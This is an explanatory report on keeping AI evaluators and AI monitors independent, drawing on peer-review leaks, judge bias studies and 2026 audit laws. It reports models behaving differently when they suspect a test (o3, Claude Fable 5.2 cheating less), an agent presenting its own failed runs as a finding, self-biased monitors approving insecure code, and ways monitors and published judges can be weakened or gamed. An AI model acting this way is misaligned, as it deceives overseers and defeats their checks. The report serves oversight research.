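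The reset probably hurt some honest authors. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), ICLR in 2024 and 2025 accepted 56% to 58% of papers whose scores rose after the authors replied to criticism, compared with 8% to 12% of those whose scores stayed the same. Better papers are more likely to win reviewers over, so the higher score doesn't explain the whole gap. The new area chairs could still read the discussion and had to judge how it would have ended. But some reviewers may have written their comments under pressure, so the reset could not remove all of the leak's effects.

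ICLR later found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but such a comparison could easily miss a few dozen corrupted decisions among 13,763.

The leak did more harm than signing had done at the BMJ partly because of its timing. In the 1999 trial, the editors planned to reveal a reviewer's name only when they told the author their decision. An angry author could still hold a grudge but could no longer change the outcome. The ICLR names came out while reviewers could still change their scores. This favours naming AI evaluators only after a decision is made, with a substitute ready if a name leaks early.

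Other conferences mostly responded by threatening punishment. ACL, the main association for research on language technology, warned that anyone who used the leaked names could face rejection and a multi-year ban. In *To Our Reviewers* (2025), ICML also announced that it would double its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for security audits. Reviewers' anonymity depends on whoever stores their names, and conferences had been relying on a platform that could not afford the audits it needed.

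Some researchers reacted to the leak by calling for fully open review, which would also show reviewers the authors' names. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how this might affect authors by comparing ICLR papers already posted online, where reviewers could find the authors' names, with papers that had not been posted. Scores rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, but slightly more steeply for those posted online. Over the full range of prestige, the extra advantage was small, between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, but it was concentrated among borderline papers. AI evaluators almost always know whose model they are testing, so they may need to guard against the same bias.

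### Working out a name without a leak

Anonymous reviewers can be identified from their writing. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, removed the names from signed reviews and had software look for a paper by the same person, typically among 414 papers in the same broad field. The software compared each review's technical terms and writing style with those of each paper's abstract and its authors' replies to reviewers. It ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of reviews, and a stronger language model raised this to 56.4%. Guessing would have succeeded about 0.5% of the time. Rewriting the reviews with AI to disguise their style did not fully prevent identification.

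The test was easier than a real search in one way, because the right paper was always among the candidates, while many reviewers have no paper at the same conference. It also covered only 298 reviews, and finding the right paper doesn't show which of its co-authors wrote the review. But a developer trying to identify the author of an anonymous AI evaluation would have far fewer than 414 candidates, and may have read many of their earlier reports. An anonymous evaluator should at least have a colleague rewrite her report, though even that may not hide her from a developer that knows the field.

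### Whose word readers take

Critics of anonymous review argue that nobody should have to trust a judgement its author won't sign. The trials didn't test whether a signature makes people believe a review. In the 1999 trial, the authors rated copies of the reviews without the reviewers' names, and the raters in the psychiatry trial didn't see names either. In the 2010 trial, the reviewers in both groups signed. The researchers were measuring how good the reviews were, and hiding names from the raters was the right way to do that.

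Surveys have found different levels of support for naming reviewers. When van Rooyen and colleagues asked 346 BMJ authors in 1998, 55% wanted to know who reviewed their papers and 26% did not want reviewers identified. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites another survey in which 75% supported anonymity for reviewers and 17% opposed it. Both surveys measured the preferences of people inside science, so they don't show what a signature does for an outside reader.

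The journals' policies on signing had little to do with their results. The BMJ found no benefit to quality but adopted signing anyway, because its editors thought it unjust for hidden reviewers to judge named authors. The British Journal of Psychiatry found a small benefit, yet *Open versus blind peer review* lists it among the journals that use single-blind review. Most readers of either journal would not recognise the reviewers' names. They rely on the journal to pick competent reviewers and ignore bad advice, and the journal risks its reputation if it fails to do so.

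An anonymous report need not lose much credibility when a trusted editor vouches for the reviewer. A signature is most useful to specialists who know the reviewer's work and to anyone checking for conflicts of interest.

### When the editor is weak or partial

This arrangement fails if the editor can't tell good work from bad. According to Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, a company that detects AI-written text judged 21% of ICLR 2026's more than 75,000 reviews to be entirely the work of AI. ICLR ran two detectors itself and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged, but left them to judge the quality of those reviews. It also planned to drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work. Reviewers were anonymous to authors but not to the organisers, and many apparently still thought they could submit AI-written reviews without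 consequences.

Rules don't help much if the editor can't see whether reviewers follow them. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models at all. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under this ban admitted using one anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). An editor may not even know who the reviewers are. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 uncovered 94 profiles of reviewers and their supervisors that involved fake identities.

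Editors can punish the worst offenders without naming them. In 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because they involved reviewers who had abandoned their duties or submitted extremely poor reviews. *Position* (2026), which proposes credits to reward good reviewing, argues that such penalties catch only people who leave indisputable evidence, while most bad reviewing is subtler. The penalty may also harm co-authors who did nothing wrong.

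A biased editor is harder to detect than a weak one. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that papers with the same score were accepted at different rates in different research areas. For papers scoring about 5 in 2026, the typical gap in acceptance rates between two areas was 6 percentage points. Area chairs may have had good reasons, since reviewers in some fields may be more generous than in others. But the conference did not publish its criteria for each area, so a reader can't tell a sensible adjustment from favouritism.

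In AI evaluation, whoever chooses the evaluators and decides what the public sees is the closest equivalent to an editor. Under a confidential contract, the developer does both, much like an author who picks her own reviewers, keeps their names secret and summarises their reports. Bucknall and colleagues suggested that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators. Such a body would be a better editor if it took no money from developers and had the expertise to recognise careless work. It could verify evaluators privately and then let them choose how much to reveal. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes this approach for science, including escrowed identity.

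Readers would still need a way to check the accreditation body. It could publish its evaluators' reports without names, as the Elsevier journals did, along with its own decision and the reasons for it. If three evaluators warned about a model and the body passed it anyway, outsiders would know to question the body's leaders, who could answer under their own names.

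## AI systems that judge or monitor other AI systems

Some ICLR reviewers seem to have left their reviewing to a language model. AI developers openly use language models to review their models' output, because those models produce far more text than people could read.

A judge is a model that reads another model's output, along with instructions such as "rate this answer's accuracy from 0 to 5", and returns a score or a ranking. A monitor reads records of activity, such as the commands an AI agent has run, and scores how suspicious they look. If the score crosses a threshold, software either blocks the action or flags the record for a person to review.

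In a hypothetical example, a company's agents produce 10,000 records a day, ten of which show something harmful. With the alert threshold at 6 out of 10, the monitor flags nine of the harmful records and 300 harmless ones. With the threshold at 8, it flags five harmful records and 20 harmless ones. Raising the threshold removes four true alarms, the same result as pressing a human evaluator to drop them, but the manager who raised it can truthfully say that nobody had time to read 300 false alarms a day.

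### Identity and pressure without a career

A developer that can edit an AI monitor can influence its findings without bribes or threats, by retraining the model, rewording its instructions, moving the threshold or installing an update. Even a change made for innocent reasons can alter the findings. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared judges trained to have different characters and found that they gave different scores to identical stories. Whoever trains a judge therefore partly determines its verdicts, and that is often the developer whose models the judge checks.

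Outsiders also learn less from a model's name than from a person's, because two monitors running the same model can give different results if their instructions or thresholds differ. To identify an AI overseer, outsiders need to know the exact model version, the monitor's instructions and threshold, and which records it receives.

An AI monitor has no salary or reputation to lose, so the people who run it have to answer for its mistakes. Its verdicts are in one way easier to check than a human evaluator's. An investigator can save a copy of the monitor and rerun it on a case with only the developer's name changed to see whether the verdict changes, which isn't possible with a person who remembers the first verdict.

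### Preference for their own answers

AI judges can be biased even when nobody has tampered with them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, seeing them in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

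All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The study's figures imply these average ranks for four of them, where 1 is best:

| Model | Its own answers, ranked by itself | The same answers, ranked by the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

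Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, but the other models mostly ranked that answer highly too. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers from the middle of the ranking to near the top, so a ranking based on Sol alone would be badly misleading. Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so nobody knows yet which judge agrees most closely with a doctor's opinion.

Other researchers think studies have exaggerated self-preference. A model may answer a hard question wrongly and then, when judging, pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known studies with a control for this uncertainty. The uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant with the control.

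This objection has less force against the medical study. An unsure judge would tend to push every answer towards the middle of the list, which could explain why Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own poor answers slightly higher than the other models did. But uncertainty can't explain Sol's result, because the other models already placed Sol's answers near the middle.

Some self-preference is also justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Harmful bias remained mainly where the judge was bad at the task. This is worrying for oversight because a monitor may have to check a model more capable than itself.

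A model can also make careless mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. In an example from an earlier article about such tests, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. An AI evaluator that made this mistake in a safety test could judge a dangerous model harmless.

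### Whether hiding names helps

Hiding the author's name from an AI judge is easy but may do little to reduce self-preference, the judge's tendency to favor its own answers. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by about 8%. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style or formatting.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, and then scored one another's choices. The models wrote no prose, so the judges had no writing style to favour. Self-preference on the average score disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

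But in a second experiment, the judges scored the same choices about 0.4 points higher out of 7 when the label read "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, whether or not the label was true. The two studies' results may differ because this label explicitly identified the work as the judge's own, while the medical judges saw only model names.

Where an action appears in a conversation can affect a model's judgment of it more than a statement of who produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as monitors of code and of actions taken with software tools. The models rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve insecure code. In another, the chance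 of rating working code above faulty code fell from 99% to 89%. Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect.

The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just produced, and much weaker when it rated examples others had written in advance. Developers often test monitors on such examples, so they may overestimate how well a monitor will work in practice. A developer can reduce the problem by having a different model do the review, or at least by starting a new conversation.

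Better judging methods reduce bias in some tests but not in others. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other AI judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. More capable models were often no fairer. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time cut self-preference bias by 31.5% on average. The medical judges also scored five separate qualities, but their bias was about the same (1.26 places) when they skipped this scoring. They were free to ignore those scores when they ranked the answers, which may explain why the results differ.

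### Mistakes in common

The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another company, but it may still favour models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance by how often two models make the same mistakes. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form it is

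k = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If both are right 90% of the time, e is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If they actually match on 91% of questions, k is 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. Goel and colleagues' own version also considers whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

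In one study, nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

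Among 130 models, mistakes also grew more alike as the models became more capable, even across developers. If this trend has continued, the best available judges may increasingly miss the same things. However, the models are now old, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. They also note that they found a correlation between similarity and higher marks but did not show that similarity causes them.

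*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a newer study of judges that assess text about images, found a similar pattern within one model family. When one Qwen-based model judged another, it favoured that model in nine of 12 pairings.

### Published tests and secret tests

If an evaluator publishes its AI judge, outsiders can rerun it, look for bias and check that the evaluator used it as described. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) recommends much of this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, including disclosure of the judge's instructions, its version and the extent to which people checked its verdicts.

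But a developer can also train its model to score well with a published judge, by generating many answers and training on those the judge scores highest. Scores then rise even if the judge rewards the wrong thing. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, so a developer could have gained more than a place by doubling the length of its model's answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that developers may optimise systems for a judge's biases in this way.

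A secret test avoids this problem, but the public must trust whoever runs it. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme called AITE, which tests models on data that developers have not seen. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), outside researchers supply unpublished datasets, each with a task. NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party, then publishes each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty.

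According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. They therefore measure useful abilities more than danger, but a safety test could use the same design. AITE started with results from one model, and NIST cautions that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

The test data must also stay secret during the test. As Bucknall and colleagues pointed out, a developer that runs the connection to its model can record every question. Published scores also reveal some information about the test. If a score has a standard error of two points and a developer can submit 20 equally good versions, the best will score about 3.7 points too high on average. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce this advantage.

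Evaluators can disclose some information about their tests and withhold the rest. ISED suggests withholding a large part of each test, having impartial third parties hold the data, and giving trusted bodies more detail than the public. Evaluators could also publish questions after retiring them, much as the Federal Reserve publishes its meeting transcripts years later.

### Models that recognise a test

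Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from learning the answers in advance, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

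A more recent model showed a larger change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

A published test is probably easy for a model to recognise, because the model's training data may include descriptions of it. A secret test can still look artificial, and outsiders cannot inspect it to check. A model could pass either kind of test and still behave worse in ordinary use.

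Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it suspects a test. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which the model's text expressed this suspicion 0.8% of the time, but its internal workings showed signs of it 6.5% of the time. Evaluators need access to those internal workings to look for such signs, and under the contracts OpenAI and Anthropic offer, that access depends on the developer.

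### Taking control away from the developer

An outside body could approve a monitor's model, instructions and threshold, keep a copy, and regularly check that the developer was running the same version. This would stop a developer from quietly weakening the monitor, but it could also leave an old monitor watching much more capable agents. The body would need to review the approved version every few months and allow urgent repairs in between.

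*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one model for judging, so that no system under test uses it, but warns that models share so much training data that some bias may remain. An open-weight model would suit this role because the outside body could keep its own copy and the developer could run the model without sending confidential records elsewhere. But a developer could also train its models against the judge, and AISI found that the best open-weight model was several months behind closed ones at hacking tasks.

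A log of changes takes less work and gives the developer more freedom. Each entry would record what changed, when, why and who approved it, along with the number of flags before and after. The outside body should receive entries as they are made, so that nobody can rewrite them later. Unlike the public, the body needs the engineers' names, because it may have to ask them why flags fell by half in the week before a release. A log can't prevent a bad change, and it is useful only if somebody reads it.

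Using several unrelated judges protects against the bias of any one of them. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful records independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 5% do. The outside body should therefore choose monitors that make different mistakes, and choosing them from different companies doesn't guarantee this. More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless records, again independently, the three together will flag about 14%.

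The most direct way to check a monitor is to plant known cases of misbehaviour among the records it reviews, then publish how many it catches and how many harmless records it flags. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, which suggests that developers should not be the only ones testing their monitors. An outside body could publish the error rates while keeping the planted cases secret. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted cases, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious decline.

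Planted cases have to resemble real misbehaviour, or a monitor may do better on them than it does in ordinary use. They should include actions that agents took themselves, since Khullar and colleagues found that ready-made examples can make a monitor look better than it is. Before each update, the body could run the old and new versions of the monitor on the same cases, and refuse the update if the new version catches fewer.

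## Laws and proposals for protecting AI evaluators and holding them to account

In 2026, most outside evaluators could still check a developer's models and monitors only if the developer invited them. That year Illinois passed a law that will make audits compulsory, while California and Connecticut set up ways to approve evaluators without requiring developers to hire them. These laws do much more to regulate evaluators' conduct than to stop developers from punishing evaluators who behave well.

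### Illinois: compulsory audits with named auditors

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

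The auditor checks whether the company has published rules for managing catastrophic risks, followed them and made the other disclosures the law requires. The law lists the topics those rules must cover but leaves most of their content to the company. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the rules are strict enough, so a company with weak rules could pass easily.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the audit provisions don't stop a developer from switching auditors the year after a critical report, which is the weakness Brundage and colleagues saw in fixed fees.

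Every report must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days the company must publish a copy, which it may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. None of these reasons obviously covers an auditor's name, so the public should normally learn who did the work. The audit provisions also entitle state officials only to a redacted copy, so the company initially decides what its regulator can read.

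Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor without notes may later struggle to defend a disputed finding.

The law does more for the developer's own staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who used it and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Staff can also call the attorney general's hotline. These rules cover employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents, a description that fits a developer's safety team much better than an outside auditor. Even for an employee, anonymity can be little help. It would have been little use to Tomek Korbak at OpenAI, whose job included talking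 to METR openly.

### California: a licence and a register

California's two laws formally took effect on 9 September 2026, but most of what they set up is not yet in place. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to decide how it will approve independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI systems. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. It should not rely on that company for its operations or management.

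The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, security lapses, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, objectivity or competence. The last ground could cover serious misconduct that the drafters did not foresee. A developer could also use it to attack an evaluator after an unwelcome finding, much as President Trump used an old mortgage application to try to remove Lisa Cook. The effect of this ground will depend largely on how much evidence the agency demands.

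Under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's changing text, *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Approval is therefore less valuable to developers, so they have less reason to volunteer for an assessment, but also less reason to bribe or threaten anyone to get a false pass.

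From 2029, the second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires anyone who sells or conducts an audit needed for compliance with California law to join a public register. Each auditor gets a number, and the state publishes the auditor's business name, qualifications and procedures. Most evaluations of frontier models may fall outside this rule because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, California does not require independent audits of frontier developers.

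The register mainly lists firms rather than people. The "AI auditor", which can be a company, signs the statement in each report. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), each individual auditor would have signed.

Lawmakers also weakened the rule on jobs. The original proposal would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them only from seeking, discussing or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit. An analyst who applied to the developer in week two of a three-week evaluation would break this rule, but she could apply the day after the evaluation ended. The developer could still influence her during the evaluation by hinting that it was hiring.

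| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Whose names does the law call for? | Everyone on the audit, plus the lead auditor's signature | No rule on individuals | The auditing business |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The assessed company may pay | The audited company may pay |
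| What counts as independence? | No financial interest either way, and no pay by result | No dependence on the company, and no pay by result | No impairing interest, no auditing one's own work, and no job talks during the audit |
| Who can remove an auditor? | No licence to withdraw | A state agency | The same agency |
| Does it protect auditors from developers? | Not in the audit provisions | No | No |

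AB 1405 forbids retaliation only by an auditing firm against staff who report it for breaking the law. Anybody can report an auditor for misconduct, including an employee of a developer the auditor has just criticised. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain why and give it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. That should defeat a baseless complaint, though a five-person non-profit might still spend weeks answering one. Licensed accountants instead follow their profession's independence rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

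### Connecticut, Congress and the EU

Connecticut is running a small trial under HB 5222, which became *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five bodies to verify AI systems, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, says companies choose whether to take part. Kalkar and colleagues report that a verified company can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This is a milder form of the reward that California dropped, so companies still have some of the same temptation to obtain a false pass.

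In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act of July 2026 would have required very large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department. None of the three main federal proposals had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One was a revised FRONTIER Act. Another, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, was a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

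All three would let the government block dangerous models. An evaluator working for such a regulator would not need the developer's goodwill to get access. But if her warning could block a release, the developer would have more reason to pressure her or her superiors. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably also dismiss the regulator's head at will.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers evaluators more protection than any of the three state audit laws in the table. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that, under the code, companies should use qualified outside evaluators for models that could pose risks across society. The exceptions are when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already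 assessed, or when the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain safety rules. The ban on technical retaliation matters because a developer can hurt an evaluator without going to court, by closing its account. But the promise doesn't oblige a company to choose the same evaluator next time.

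### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own. Leading AI companies would finance the fund, and each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

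An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate evaluators between companies after a set period. Evaluators could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The reporting channel and sanctions address pressure on evaluators directly, while the fund mainly addresses the influence of fees.

The plan would start with voluntary contributions through an industry body. If one company provided $50 million of a $150 million fund, it could put a third of the evaluators' budget at risk by threatening to leave, even without knowing who the evaluators are. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it placed in a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

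They would therefore make companies pay by law, as listed American companies pay for the PCAOB, the regulator of their auditors. Their scheme would work like this:

1. The fund charges each company a fee in advance, based on how much evaluation its models need.
2. Approved evaluators submit plans stating the question, the model version, their methods and the access they require.
3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects inadequate plans and compares the cost of the rest. The company can object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of skill, but cannot pick its own.
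4. The fund pays the evaluator for completing each stage. She earns no more for a pass, and no more for finding extra faults.
5. A reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the first evaluator can veto.

A separate arbitrator would settle disputes about access, and its decisions would bind the company. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that she had too little to reach a conclusion, so a developer could no longer pass by withholding evidence. Without the arbitrator, a fund might pay METR well for an evaluation, but METR could still be given the wrong transcripts.

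The people running the fund would not receive the findings, so that they couldn't punish an evaluator for raising an alarm. This protection looks weak, because the overall result of every evaluation would still be public. A developer that could no longer win over evaluators might instead lobby to get friendly people onto the committee that assigns evaluators. If the committee had to choose at random among the adequate plans, it would have fewer chances to do favours.

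Two of the paper's authors work at Humane Intelligence, a company that sells evaluation infrastructure, and could benefit if that market grew. Still, the paper's main idea matches what worked in Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

### An auditor of auditors

A fund also needs to know which evaluators are good. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies tend to call one of a handful of familiar names, so a good reputation may reflect fame more than careful work.

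Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, giving them public authority, but the body could revise them faster than a government agency could. It could discipline auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a certification programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, since an expert in cybersecurity may know little about biological weapons.

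Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit can prove. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her, while at the highest she can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading companies, and say nobody can yet carry out the top two. A body that oversees auditors could then penalise a firm that checked a company's documents but wrote as though it had ruled out lying.

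In the reviews Kalkar and colleagues describe, the supervising body would inspect a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew a credible complaint. It would accept the work, require corrections, or declare it seriously deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to pay for more testing, and one with serious or repeated failures would stop receiving new assignments. Separate certification bodies could also add simulated cases to an evaluator's ordinary work without telling her which ones were simulated.

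To do this, the body must know who evaluated what. The public does not need to know, so reports can be signed or anonymous. But the body then becomes a target for pressure itself. A developer that cannot persuade an evaluator to withdraw a warning may try to persuade the body that her methods were poor, and politicians can put pressure on it when they approve its standards. It would be safer if the body had to repeat a disputed test before punishing anyone for its result, and had to publish its reasons. Its staff would still need protection. A firm can also try to get information held by the people who oversee it, as KPMG did when it obtained the PCAOB's secret inspection plans.

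### Safe harbour for good-faith testing

Many people test models without an invitation, and funds and accreditors may not hear of them until they publish. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave such researchers comprehensive protection. Companies' terms often prohibited the tests researchers needed to run, such as trying to get round a model's safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that testers who follow agreed rules will not lose their accounts or face legal action.

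In traditional software security, companies voluntarily promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, and the US Justice Department has added legal safeguards. An AI version could require the researcher to follow published rules on matters such as users' private data and reporting dangerous flaws. The developer would agree not to sue or suspend her for work within those rules. If it thought she had broken them, it would have to prove this to somebody outside the company before closing her account, except in an emergency.

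The third step, having an outsider decide who acted in good faith, is essential because a developer that makes this decision itself can withdraw the protection whenever it dislikes a result. However, the outsider then becomes a target for pressure. A developer could also follow the rule and still reject the researcher's next job application.

Brundage and colleagues would extend safe harbours to auditors who follow established best practice, while trying to preserve legal recourse for people harmed by bad audits. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, went much further. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would have protected licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Under that wording, an IVO that carelessly passed a dangerous model would have the same immunity as one sued by a developer for raising an alarm in good faith.

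Dal Bó and colleagues identified this problem with immunity for officials. A narrower law could protect evaluators from lawsuits brought by the developer over accurate findings, but let people sue an evaluator if they are injured by a system it carelessly passed. Evaluators would then need insurance. Fathom reports that nobody has settled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the model is liable when a system passes and later causes harm, and that this uncertainty discourages people from entering the field.

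### Keeping an evaluator's tests private

Legal protection cannot stop a developer from reading an evaluator's questions as she sends them. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as half of a mutual privacy problem. Let P_M and P_E be what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep secret, and R_M and R_E what each needs from the other. The problem arises when both overlaps contain something:

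P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need to examine a model's internal workings, which the developer regards as a trade secret. The developer may want a record of everything she runs, to make sure she isn't copying the model, but that record would contain any test she wants to keep secret. A confidentiality agreement might be enough if only one side had secrets, but here each side has reason to distrust the other with its own.

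Bucknall and colleagues consider both cryptography and special hardware as solutions. With hardware, the developer could encrypt the model and the evaluator could encrypt her questions. Both would send them to a sealed computing environment, which decrypts them inside, runs a program that both sides have inspected, and releases only the agreed scores. Before sending anything, each side would check a certificate from the hardware showing that it is running that program and nothing else.

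The environment can also produce a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. If the developer later releases a model with the same fingerprint, outsiders know that the evaluator tested those weights. The evaluator can also publish a fingerprint of her questions and release the questions once she retires them. Readers can then confirm that she didn't make the test easier after seeing the results.

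Cryptography could in principle do the same without trusted hardware, by computing on data that stays encrypted, but it needs too much computing power to be practical for the largest models. Trusted hardware is more practical but requires some trust in its manufacturer and whoever runs it. A developer that owned the machines, or bought billions of dollars' worth of chips from the manufacturer, would need to be monitored.

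Sealed tests suit fixed questions better than open-ended work. METR's investigators had to read transcripts, notice that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, and ask for more material, which no program agreed on in advance could have done. The method also doesn't hide the evaluator's identity.

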